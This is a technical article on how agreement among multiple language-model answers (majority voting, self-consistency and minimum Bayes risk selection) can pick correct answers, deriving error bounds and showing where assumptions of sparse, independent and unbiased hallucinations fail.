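# Choosing the right answer by agreement alone: error bounds for consensus selection when hallucinations are sparse and independent

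## How agreement can stand in for an answer key, and what must be assumed

Consensus selection chooses among several answers to one question without an answer key, by keeping the answer that agrees best with the rest. People mainly use it today with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can produce many different answers to the same question. Some of those answers will be hallucinations, which are plausible but false. Each answer being compared is a *candidate*. The correct answer is the *ground truth*, which may be available to an evaluator but not to the selection rule.

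Suppose someone asks a model eight times what year the Brooklyn Bridge opened, and it answers 1883 five times and 1876, 1885 and 1890 once each. Most people would correctly settle on 1883 without looking it up. They have a better reason than the majority count, because guesses should scatter over the many possible years. If eight guesses fell independently and evenly over fifty plausible years, five of them would coincide about once in 120,000 tries. By contrast, a model that produces the right year 60% of the time gives exactly five right answers out of eight 28% of the time.

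The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the same argument in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). False witnesses could tell any of a huge number of stories, so they are unlikely to match by chance. Lewis added that each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with. If a model produced 1883 just as often whether or not the bridge opened in that year, five answers of 1883 would be no evidence that it did.

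Agreement among five people shouldn't be trusted when something other than the truth explains it. If all five copied from the same almanac, their answers count as only one. A false date can also win without any copying during the questioning, if a model learned it from many web pages that repeat it. A *wrong consensus* is a case in which the answer with the most agreement is false.

### The selection rules

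For short answers, the rule can return the most frequent answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. Statisticians call this plurality voting. Language-model researchers usually call it self-consistency, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, define as returning the answer the samples agree on most often. The winning answer is an estimate of the *mode*, the answer the model gives most often in the long run. Someone still has to decide which answers are the same ("1883" and "in May 1883", for instance), but this is easy for dates, numbers and multiple-choice letters.

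Counting doesn't work for longer texts, because no two summaries of a statute match word for word. The rule instead picks the most central answer, which is the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. Suppose drafts A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C of 0.4, and A and C of 0.3. The averages are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C, so the rule picks B. This is called *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) selection. "Risk" is the expected loss from choosing a candidate, where loss means dissimilarity to the other answers the model might have given. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) presents one such rule, Meta's HUMBR, as a remedy for hallucination in legal and compliance work. Counting is a special case of MBR selection, because if similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for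 all others, the most central answer is the most frequent one.

Either rule can come with a *consensus threshold*, a level of agreement below which the system declines to answer. The five matching dates make up 62.5% of the eight, so a threshold of 50% accepts 1883, while a threshold of 75% leaves the question open, perhaps for a person to settle. A higher threshold makes the system decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. It protects against errors when the candidates scatter, but if seven of the eight had repeated the same false date, that date would have passed either threshold.

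### Three meanings of "sparse"

The case for all these rules depends on errors being sparse, independent and unbiased. "Sparse" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because writers use it to mean three different things.

"Sparse" can mean that few candidates are wrong. A model that gets a bridge's opening year right in seven answers out of eight has sparse errors in this sense, whatever the eighth answer is.

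Sparse hallucinations can mean dispersed errors, so that wrong candidates seldom coincide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example. An openly available model was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, with the instruction to respond only if it knew the answer. It gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates were wrong, but no two matched, so a rule with a consensus threshold would have correctly returned no answer.

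When wrong answers are dispersed, the correct answer can win with well under half the votes. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% on each draw and no single wrong answer has more than 5%. The *margin*, meaning the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one, is then at least 25 percentage points, and the correct answer will probably win a large vote. Now suppose a second model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. It is right more often than the first model on a single draw, but its margin is −5 points, so the wrong answer will probably win a large vote. Under the definition in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the margin is positive exactly when the correct answer is the single most probable answer.

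Finally, in long texts, "sparse" can mean few errors per answer. Fang and colleagues begin with the concern that a single hallucinated clause can do damage in a legal document. If ten drafts of a forty-clause summary each contain one invented clause, in a different place each time, a grader who allows no errors would fail all ten, although each is 97.5% right. The drafts agree strongly, and for any given clause, at least nine of the ten are right. But a rule that must return one whole draft will return one with an invented clause.

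Hallucinations can easily be sparse in one of these senses without being sparse in another, so showing one doesn't support an argument that needs another. In discussing "sparse hallucination", Fang and colleagues rely on dispersal when they observe that models tend to hallucinate differently, and on the error rate when they calculate how often their method should fail.

### Independence on one question and across many

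Errors are independent when knowing that one candidate is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Whether this holds depends on what is already known, so the same eight answers can count as independent in one analysis and heavily correlated in another.

Take a single fixed question. A language model turns the prompt into probabilities over possible continuations, and the software produces an answer by drawing from those probabilities at random. If it starts afresh from the same prompt each time, nothing carries over from one answer to the next. It is like taking a ball from an urn, noting the colour and putting it back. The urn may hold mostly wrong answers; the draws are independent all the same. (This stops being true if the candidates can see one another, as when several models debate, or if the software branches several candidates off the same opening passage.)

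Suppose a test pools many questions, and each candidate is right with probability 0.9 on the easy half and 0.1 on the hard half. Over the whole test, a candidate is right half the time. But if one candidate is wrong, the question is probably hard, and a second candidate for that question is wrong with probability 0.82. The *error correlation*, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for identical behaviour, is 0.64. This is the variance of the success rate across questions (0.16) divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome over the whole test (0.25). The correlation comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions, since no candidate has influenced any other.

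Bay and Yearick therefore distinguish within-problem correlation from between-problem correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) make the same distinction in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, writing that independence can fail given the item or over items. Only failure given the item would mean that repeated draws from one model are less independent than they look.

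The distinction is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry on the mathematics of when majorities are right, warns that voters who never influence one another can still err together because they have heard the same witness, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. Holding all such common causes fixed can restore independence, but some of the fixed circumstances are misleading. If a witness seems honest but lies, each juror may well be more likely to be wrong than right, and adding jurors then makes a wrong majority more likely.

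Fixing the question similarly makes a model's draws independent, so any remaining problem lies in the distribution they come from. On a single question, therefore, the assumption that usually fails is that errors are *unbiased*, meaning that they do not pull all the candidates the same way. When errors are unbiased, the truth is the most likely short answer, or the long-run average if the answers are numbers.

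Such a pull can be quite ordinary. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives five answers from a small open model to the question of how long a line all the people of Australia would make if they joined hands. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. Four of the model's answers were between 2.5 and 4 million, and the fifth was 25 million. All five sensibly multiplied the population by an arm span, but four then reported about a tenth of the product they had worked out. The combined estimate (a geometric mean, the usual average for quantities that range over powers of ten) was ten times too small. Fortuna and Bertalanič drew this case at random from a pool of questions on which the answers were close together and jointly wrong, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

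### One formula for numerical answers

When the candidates are numbers, a single formula holds all three assumptions. Let the rule return the plain average of N candidates. Write b for the shared bias, the distance between the candidates' long-run average and the truth; σ for the spread of individual candidates around that long-run average; and ρ for the error correlation, here the correlation between two candidates' deviations from that average. Then

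mean squared error = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Averaging leaves b unchanged because every candidate shares it. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of candidates, divided by N². The N pairs that match a candidate with itself contribute σ² each, and the N(N − 1) pairs of different candidates contribute ρσ² each, which gives the expression after the plus sign. Ueda and Nakano published a more general version in 1996, in which candidates may differ in bias and spread, and *DICE* (2021) restates it for groups of neural networks. Fortuna and Bertalanič apply the formula to language models and write the second part as σ² divided by N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). That divisor is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent candidates whose average would have the same variance as the average of the N correlated ones.

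Unbiased errors mean b = 0 and independent errors mean ρ = 0. Sparseness enters through σ. If 24 candidates in every 25 are exactly right and the remaining one misses by 50, as often upwards as downwards, then σ is 10. If only one candidate in 100 misses by that much, σ falls to 5. (With errors as sparse as this the most frequent answer would do better than the average, which lets every bad miss in a little.)

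For σ = 10, the formula gives the following errors, with square roots taken so that they are in the same units as the answers.

| Shared bias b | Error correlation ρ | One candidate | 16 candidates | Unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

When all the assumptions hold, sixteen candidates cut the error to a quarter. A bias half the size of the spread more than doubles the remaining error. So does a correlation of 0.3 between candidates, which reduces the effective sample size from sixteen to 2.9. A thousand more candidates would not help much in either case.

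The lower two rows can describe the same problem in two ways. Suppose a model's answers run 5 too high on half of all questions and 5 too low on the other half, with a standard deviation of 10 on each question. Someone who studies one question at a time finds b = 5 or −5 and ρ = 0, and sixteen candidates give a root error of 5.6. Someone who pools the questions finds b = 0, because the biases cancel. The total variance is now 125, of which 25 comes from differences between questions, so ρ = 0.2 and sixteen candidates have an effective sample size of 4. The root error is the square root of 125/4, which is also 5.6. A positive error correlation measured over a whole test can therefore come entirely from biases that differ between questions.

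## Proofs for short answers: how fast the most frequent answer becomes the right one

The proofs for names, dates and multiple-choice letters concern the probability that the right answer gets the most votes. Throughout, the N candidates are independent draws for one fixed question.

### Two possible answers

The oldest result is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each member votes for the right one with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (always with an odd number of members, to avoid ties). If p is below 1/2, that probability falls toward 0.

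Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the majority verdict only if it was decided by one vote. The newcomers correct a wrong verdict if both vote for the right answer, and overturn a right verdict if both vote against it. Both cases include the same number of evenly split votes, whose probability cancels in the comparison. The remaining three votes are one wrong and two right in the first case, with probability (1 − p)p², and one right and two wrong in the second, with probability p(1 − p)², where p is each voter's chance of being right. The first probability is larger exactly when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.6, going from one voter to three raises the chance of a right verdict by 0.144 − 0.096 = 0.048, to 64.8%. When p is above 1/2, this chance approaches 1 as the group grows, because the share of right votes approaches p by the law of large numbers.

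Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives a speed. The probability of a wrong majority is at most

exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) restate this bound as a standard result and note that it also covers questions with many possible answers, provided the right one has more than half the probability. At p = 0.6 and N = 101, the bound is about 0.13, while the true error is about 0.02. The bound has nearly the right exponential rate but omits another factor that shrinks the true error as N grows. Someone relying on the bound would draw about 195 candidates to get the error down to 2%, when about 101 would be enough.

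### Many possible answers

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting over many alternatives in 2001, as Karge (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. Under plurality voting, the right answer needs only a positive margin over each alternative rather than a majority.

The proof of a rate takes only a few lines. Let the right answer have probability p and each wrong answer b have probability q_b, smaller than p. Compare the right answer with just one wrong answer b. Score each candidate +1 if it is b, −1 if it is right and 0 if it is anything else, and call the total S. The wrong answer ties or wins this contest if S is at least 0. For any number s of 1 or more, s^S is at least 1 whenever S is at least 0, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the expected value of s^S. Because the candidates are independent, this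 expected value is a product of N equal factors:

(1 − p − q_b + p/s + q_b·s)^N.

The choice s = √(p/q_b) makes it smallest. The last two terms then both equal √(p·q_b), and the bracket becomes 1 − (√p − √q_b)². The right answer can only lose if some wrong answer catches up with it, so the probabilities for the separate contests can simply be added:

P(wrong winner) ≤ Σ_b (1 − (√p − √q_b)²)^N.

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states a slightly weaker form of the bound, with exp(−N(√p − √q_b)²) for each wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* uses the most common wrong answer in every term and builds on 2025 work by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives the simplest form, which needs only the margin and follows from Hoeffding's inequality.

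In the earlier example, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If it gives each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time, the three forms limit the probability that a wrong answer wins as follows.

| Form of the bound | 40 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of (1 − (√p − √q_b)²)^N | 0.17 | 0.0002 |
| Sum of exp(−N(√p − √q_b)²) | 0.21 | 0.0004 |
| 14 · exp(−N · margin²/2) | above 1 | 0.62 |

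So even though the model is wrong 70% of the time on this question, the most frequent answer among 100 candidates is almost always right. The Hoeffding form is much weaker here because it must also hold for the noisiest case with the same margin. In this example, 65% of the candidates are neither the right answer nor the particular rival, and they add no noise to the comparison between the two. The Hoeffding form needs about 355 candidates to give the same guarantee that the first form gives with 100.

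All three forms grow with the number of wrong answers, including answers that hardly ever occur. An older convergence proof in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) multiplies by the astronomically large number of possible strings below a length limit. That factor doesn't matter as N goes to infinity, but it makes the bound useless at N = 40. Grouping the wrong answers first solves the problem, because if a group's combined votes fall short of the right answer's, so do each member's. If 700,000 wrong answers share the 70% equally, they fit into 14 groups of 5%, and the bound at N = 40 is still 0.17. Open-ended questions are therefore no harder than multiple choice, as long as the errors scatter.

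If the right answer stays at 30% but one wrong answer rises to 35%, taking probability from the scattered errors, the same derivation with the roles exchanged shows that the right answer wins with probability at most (1 − (√0.35 − √0.30)²)^N, which goes to 0 as N grows. The decline is slow at first because the two answers are close. By a normal approximation, the right answer wins about 35% of the time with 40 candidates, 27% with 100 and 2.5% with 1,000. A vote among 40 candidates does slightly better than the 30% of a single draw because even a small vote weeds out the scattered errors. A developer who tested only small votes could easily conclude that voting helps and that larger votes would help more.

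The model's accuracy on a single draw is 30% before and after the change, so records of only whether each candidate was right can't show how well voting will do. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point with a pool of 20 answers, eight of them correct, from which a vote draws nine at random. The vote is right in 20% of the possible draws if the twelve wrong answers are all the same, and in 98% if they are all different.

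### How many candidates a small margin needs

After N draws, the right answer leads its closest rival by N times the margin on average, while the random fluctuation in that lead grows like the square root of N. The lead is therefore large compared with the fluctuation once N is well above 1/margin². *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gave a rough estimate of 4/margin² draws for 95% confidence. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proved that with 2·log(1/δ)/margin² draws, the vote is right with probability at least 1 − δ. It also proved that with 1/margin² draws or fewer, the vote in some cases fails with a probability that does not shrink along with the margin.

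| Margin | Vote can still fail often up to | Enough for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 16 candidates | 96 candidates |
| 10 points | 100 | about 600 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | about 15,000 |

Most of the benefit of voting therefore comes from the first few answers, on questions where the right answer leads by a comfortable margin. If the model gives the right answer 51% of the time and a single wrong answer 49% of the time, voting still helps in theory, by Condorcet's theorem, but few people will sample 15,000 answers to make the result reliable.

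Huang and colleagues also compare voting with selection by an outside scorer. If the scorer always ranks the correct answer first, one correct candidate is enough, and the number of candidates needed grows only as 1/margin. At a margin of 10 points, about 60 candidates then suffice for 95%, a tenth of what voting needs. This comparison assumes a perfect scorer, and real scorers make mistakes.

Two models with the same margin can need very different numbers of candidates. The model above (30% right, 14 wrong answers at 5% each) has a margin of 25 points, and so does a model that is right 62.5% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. To guarantee an error below 1%, the first form of the bound requires 66 candidates from the first model and 143 from the second. The first model needs fewer than half as many candidates even though it is right less than half as often. Dispersed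 errors help here because they make each wrong answer rare, and a rare wrong answer adds little noise.

### Unlimited sampling

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, study voting as the number of candidates grows without limit. In that limit, the vote on each question returns the most probable answer, so accuracy on a test is the share of questions for which that answer is correct (leaving ties aside).

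Because of this limit, it is an easy mistake to apply Condorcet's theorem to a model's average accuracy. The p in the theorem has to be the probability of a right answer to the question at hand. Suppose each question in a test has two possible answers, and a model is right 60% of the time overall. With p = 0.6, the theorem predicts that a majority vote of 101 draws will be right 98% of the time. But if p is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the vote is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. Its accuracy is then about 50%, which is worse than the 60% from a single draw.

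For a finite number of candidates N, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates* splits the error rate into the share of questions with a zero or negative margin and the average of the bound over the remaining questions. Only the second part shrinks as N grows. An ideal allocation would therefore give no extra candidates to questions with a negative margin, few to easy questions, and most to those with a small positive margin. However, nobody knows the margins in advance, and the sign of a margin depends on the answer key.

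Komiyama and colleagues draw candidate answers one at a time and stop when a Bayesian calculation favours the leading answer strongly enough. They prove that this procedure returns the mode with probability 1 as its evidence threshold and its cap on candidates grow. On the MATH500 set of mathematics problems, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, an average of three candidates per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. Stopping early reduces the number of candidates needed but does not raise the maximum accuracy that choosing the most frequent answer can reach.

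Mixing models can raise the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of votes grows, because it can change which answer is most frequent. Suppose model A gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer X 45%, while model B gives the right answer 35% of the time and a different wrong answer Y 45%. With enough votes, either model alone will almost always yield a wrong answer. If half of the votes come from each model, and each gives the other's wrong answer 5% of the time, the right answer gets 37.5% of the votes on average, against 25% each for X and Y, so voting tends to select it. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Komiyama and colleagues put the unlimited-vote accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at 90.0% and that of a weaker Nvidia model at 73.0%. A weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain over GPT-OSS-20B is a single problem,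 and the result illustrates the mechanism better than it measures the size of the effect.

### When high agreement guarantees a correct mode

These results all show that the vote finds the mode quickly, but not that the mode is right. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that it is right, under an assumption about how the errors scatter.

Suppose no single wrong answer holds more than 1/L of the total probability of wrong answers. With L = 2, for example, no wrong answer accounts for more than half of the errors. If the most frequent answer's long-run share of all answers is above 1/L, that answer is correct.

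Suppose the mode is wrong. By assumption, the share of any one wrong answer is at most (1 − p)/L, where p is the probability of the right answer. Since p can't be negative, the mode's share is at most 1/L, which contradicts the premise.

If 14 wrong answers are equally common, L is 14, and a leader with 8% of the answers must be right. With L = 2, it needs more than 50%. With L = 1, a single wrong answer may account for all the errors, so the threshold is 100% and no level of agreement guarantees that the leader is right. The threshold cannot be lowered in general, because a model that never produces the right answer and divides its probability equally among L wrong ones gives each a share of exactly 1/L.

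The theorem shows that errors are unbiased when they are dispersed and agreement is high, which improves on simply assuming that the most frequent answer is correct. Two obstacles to using it in practice remain.

The theorem concerns the long-run share, and the share observed in a small sample tends to be higher because the leading answer is partly determined by luck. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate this for a model whose four answers have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The leader's observed share overstates the true 50% by 17 points on average with two candidates and by 4 points with eight. The observed share can therefore exceed the threshold of 1/L by chance, even when the assumption holds. If L = 2 and a model divides its answers equally between two wrong ones, seven or more of eight candidates will agree about 7% of the time, always on a wrong answer. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest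 a safer statistic, the fraction of candidate pairs that match. On average it equals the long-run probability that two answers match, which is never more than the mode's long-run share. If that probability is above 1/L, the mode's share must be too. In a small sample, the observed fraction still varies by chance.

Another difficulty is that computing L requires the answer key, so a user must measure it on questions with known answers and trust that it carries over to new ones. The guarantee needs L to hold on the specific question being answered, so a typical value is not enough. Typical values also give high thresholds. On questions where the mode was wrong, Khanbayov and Kurban's three models had a median L of 1.33 to 1.5, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%.

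### CITE: certifying the mode

Without any assumption about L, a user can still prove statistically that a given answer is the mode. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. The user names a target answer and a tolerated error rate, say 5%, in advance. The procedure then draws candidates one by one and may stop at any time. If the target is not the unique mode, the probability that the procedure ever certifies it is at most 5%, however often the user checks the count.

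The guarantee has to cover two kinds of rival. For rivals that have already appeared, CITE uses a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes half of the current money on the target each time. When the target comes up, the money grows by half; when the rival comes up, it halves; any other answer leaves it unchanged. If the target is no more probable than the rival, the money does not grow on average, and a classical inequality then limits the probability that it *ever* reaches 60 to 1 in 60. Reaching 60 is therefore strong evidence for the target. (The full method spreads its bets over several stake sizes. The number 60 is 3 divided by 0.05, because the method splits its 5% among three possible errors.)

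A rival that has not appeared yet has to be treated separately. An answer with probability u remains unseen after t draws with probability (1 − u)^t. CITE uses this to calculate an upper limit on the probability of any unseen answer. At the 5% level, the limit is about 35% after 12 candidates and 7% after 100. The procedure certifies the target only when a cautious lower estimate of the target's probability exceeds this limit. The expected number of candidates depends on the margin and the target's probability, but not on the number of possible answers.

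In simulations with known distributions, CITE never certified a wrong target. On a distribution meant to resemble a language model's answers, it certified the true mode within 512 candidates in 93% of runs. An earlier certificate from Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, which in effect requires the leading answer to be more probable than all the others combined, did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 candidates. When two answers were nearly tied or the answers were extremely scattered, all the methods Ota and colleagues tried rarely certified an answer.

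The user must name the target in advance, which is inconvenient in practice because the natural target is whichever answer is leading. The user can pick the leader from a first batch of candidates and test it on new ones. Choosing and testing on the same batch would void the guarantee.

Ota and colleagues note that being the mode is "logically distinct from" being correct, so a user needs a separate signal for correctness. In their test on ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified the answers of the model Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after about a dozen candidates on average. If a model gave every such patient the same wrong urgency score, its answers would be certified just as quickly. For a hospital, the certificate would rule out one source of error, chance variation in sampling, but the 5% is not the risk of a wrong decision.

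### Simulations with independence built in

Two papers from 2026 support theorems of this kind with simulations and offer them as a way to reduce hallucinations. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) ask a model the same question N times in separate conversations. If each answer is right with probability p, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.33, ten attempts include at least one right answer 98% of the time. To find a right answer, a judge (a second call to a language model) marks each answer as right or wrong, and a panel of K judge calls votes on the answers that pass. If each call accepts a wrong answer independently with probability 0.25, a panel of 17 accepts it with probability 0.012.

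The experiments used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks, such as finding the seventh word of a sentence. The model was right 46%, 33% and 59% of the time. Over 10,000 runs of the whole procedure, the failure rates fell just as the formulas predict. Rautenberg and Schippkus conclude from this that their "assumption of independence is appropriate", at least for simple tasks.

The experiments could not test the independence assumption because their judge was a program, not a language model. The program took each answer's true label, which a real judge would not have, and flipped it independently at random with probability 0.25. The model's own answers were also independent because they were fresh draws for a fixed question. Agreement between the experiments and the formulas is useful confirmation that the algebra and code are right, but barring a programming error, no result could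 have counted against the assumption.

A real judge could easily have the same error rate but behave differently. Suppose it always accepts certain wrong answers and always rejects the rest. If the ones it accepts make up a quarter of all wrong answers, a single call accepts a wrong answer 25% of the time, as with the simulated judge, but so does a panel of 17 calls. How much a panel helps therefore depends on which of these two judges a real one more closely resembles.

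Karge studies voters who may abstain. Each voter has a fixed reliability, practises on a series of questions with feedback, and votes on the final question only if it has become confident enough that its reliability exceeds a set level, such as one half. Karge proves a lower bound on the probability that the resulting majority is right, and a matching upper bound on collective hallucination, the paper's term for accepting a false item. The filter is sensible because it keeps habitually bad voters out of the count.

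The bound is loose. For 100 voters who are each right 70% of the time and all choose to vote, it guarantees a 77% chance that the majority is right after nine practice rounds, while the plain Hoeffding bound guarantees 99.97%. It also gets weaker as practice gets longer. This is a by-product of the proof, since more feedback gives voters a better idea of their own reliability.

Karge checks the limit with Monte Carlo simulations, which are many random runs of the model. The simulated voters follow the model's assumption that private judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, so they will outperform the limit if the proof is valid. But a voter learns from past questions only how reliable it is on average. A hundred voters who have all earned their confidence can still share one misconception about the final question, and the filter would let all of them vote. Measuring how often this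 happens with language models requires a record of real models' answers, including which wrong answers they give.

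## Proofs for free text: why the most central answer should be close to the truth

For free text, MBR selection uses average similarity instead of a vote count. A proof therefore has to show that a candidate resembling the others is more likely to be right, an assumption built into vote counting. Whether this holds depends on both the errors and what the similarity measure captures.

### HUMBR's rule, worked by hand

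Engineers first used MBR selection in speech recognition around 2000 and later in machine translation, as Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*. In HUMBR, Fang and colleagues adapt it to legal text with a score that mixes two measures:

similarity = α × embedding similarity + (1 − α) × ROUGE-L.

For the embedding similarity, a neural network turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily consecutively, and divides twice its length by the combined length of the texts. The weight α is typically 0.6.

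Suppose a law requires firms to keep certain records for five years, and a model drafts four answers:

- A: Firms must keep the records for five years.
- B: Firms must keep the records for at least five years.
- C: Companies have to retain records for five years.
- D: Firms must keep the records for two years.

D is a hallucination. A and B have 18 words in total and share a sequence of 8, so their ROUGE-L is 2 × 8/18, or 0.89. With an embedding similarity of 0.95, their overall similarity is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.89 = 0.93. The embedding similarities are made up, but the ROUGE-L values are exact.

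| Pair | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A and D | 7 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| B and D | 7 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The rule averages each candidate's similarity to the other three, which gives 0.84 for A, 0.82 for B, 0.70 for C and 0.77 for D. It returns A, which is correct. It would have returned no answer if the highest average had been below the consensus threshold, which Meta set at 0.8 in its deployment.

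The wrong draft D scores higher than the correct draft C because D differs from A by only one word. The threshold has the same weakness. If all four drafts had A's wording but each gave a different number of years, every pair would score about 0.86, like A and D, and the rule would return one of them even though no two drafts agreed on the number. A threshold of 0.8 on average similarity is therefore much weaker than requiring 80% of the candidates to give the same answer.

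### HUMBR's theorem and what it assumes

Fang and colleagues' Theorem A.1 is meant to show that this rule finds correct answers. Its proof rests on what they call the "sparse hallucination" assumption: correct answers lie close together, while hallucinations are dispersed. Let two correct answers have a similarity of U_high, and let any other pair have a lower similarity, U_low. If a share p of the model's answers is correct, the average scores are

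correct answer: p·U_high + (1 − p)·U_low

hallucination: p·U_low + (1 − p)·U_low = U_low.

The correct answer scores higher than a wrong one by p(U_high − U_low), which is positive however small p is. With p = 0.3, U_high = 0.9 and U_low = 0.5, the correct answer scores 0.62 and a wrong one scores 0.50.

These are long-run averages, and the proof gives no rate of convergence. But this simplified model also gives results for finite pools. A hallucination always scores U_low, and a correct candidate scores more if the pool contains another correct one. Two correct answers therefore outscore any number of scattered wrong ones. At p = 0.3, the probability of having at least two correct answers is 74% in a pool of 8 and 97% in a pool of 16.

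The theorem also requires the candidates to come from a distribution that approximates "the true posterior", by which Fang and colleagues mean the distribution of valid answers to the prompt. The proof uses this premise to replace an average over valid answers, which nobody can compute, with an average over the model's own answers. The theorem does not cover a model that usually gives the same false answer, because that model's answers do not approximate the distribution of valid answers. The proof assumes that errors are unbiased without deriving this from anything about language models.

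Fang and colleagues warn that a model's probability often concentrates on generic or hallucinated text, and they give this as a reason not to return the single most probable text. This warning can be reconciled with the theorem. Suppose a model states the correct answer half the time, in fifty wordings with a probability of 1% each, and repeats one false sentence 5% of the time. The false sentence is the most probable text, but the fifty correct wordings resemble one another and together outweigh it. MBR selection therefore improves on returning the most probable text here, but it still depends on the correct wordings outweighing every group of similar wrong answers, which the theorem assumes.

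### When the wrong answers also resemble one another

The argument extends to wrong answers that cluster. Let q be the share of answers in the largest wrong cluster, and suppose that two answers from this cluster are as similar as two correct ones. A member of the wrong cluster then scores q·U_high + (1 − q)·U_low, and the correct answer's lead becomes

(p − q)(U_high − U_low).

The rule favors a correct answer only if p exceeds q. The difference p − q is the same margin as in the proofs for short answers, except that clusters of similar texts replace identical answers. In this model, the rule returns a correct answer exactly when the pool contains more correct candidates than members of any one wrong cluster. The earlier bounds for plurality voting therefore apply here too, and they also fail when the margin is negative.

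The size of U_high − U_low also matters, because real similarities vary from pair to pair. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, the correct answer leads by 0.04 if the two levels are 0.9 and 0.5, but by only 0.01 if they are 0.9 and 0.8. Chance differences in wording can easily outweigh a lead of 0.01. In the records example, the difference has the wrong sign for some pairs, since A is more similar to the false draft D than to the correct draft C.

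Translation researchers have seen this problem in practice. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, as the similarity in MBR selection. The chosen translations had more wrong numbers and names than those from a standard search for probable text, or from MBR selection with other measures. COMET was relatively insensitive to such errors, and retraining it on extra synthetic examples did not fully fix this. In legal text, where much depends on numbers and names, the same insensitivity would be a serious flaw.

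One remedy is to measure whether the texts agree on the facts. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) does this for news summaries, using a similarity based on whether one summary follows from or contradicts another. The results were scored with FIZZ, an automatic check of a summary against its article. On one news dataset, choosing by consensus alone raised the average FIZZ score from 39.4 to 47.3 when the summaries were randomly sampled, but lowered it from 68.4 to 60.6 when they came from a search for probable text. Comparing facts is clearly sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the most central summary is the most faithful one.

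The formula for the lead also assumes that both clusters are equally tight. Suppose correct answers vary in wording and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, while the wrong answers repeat a stock phrase exactly and have a similarity of 1. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.5. With p = 0.40 and q = 0.25, a correct answer scores 0.620 and a wrong one 0.625. The wrong answer wins, even though correct answers lead by 15 points, because the wrong answers are more similar to one another.

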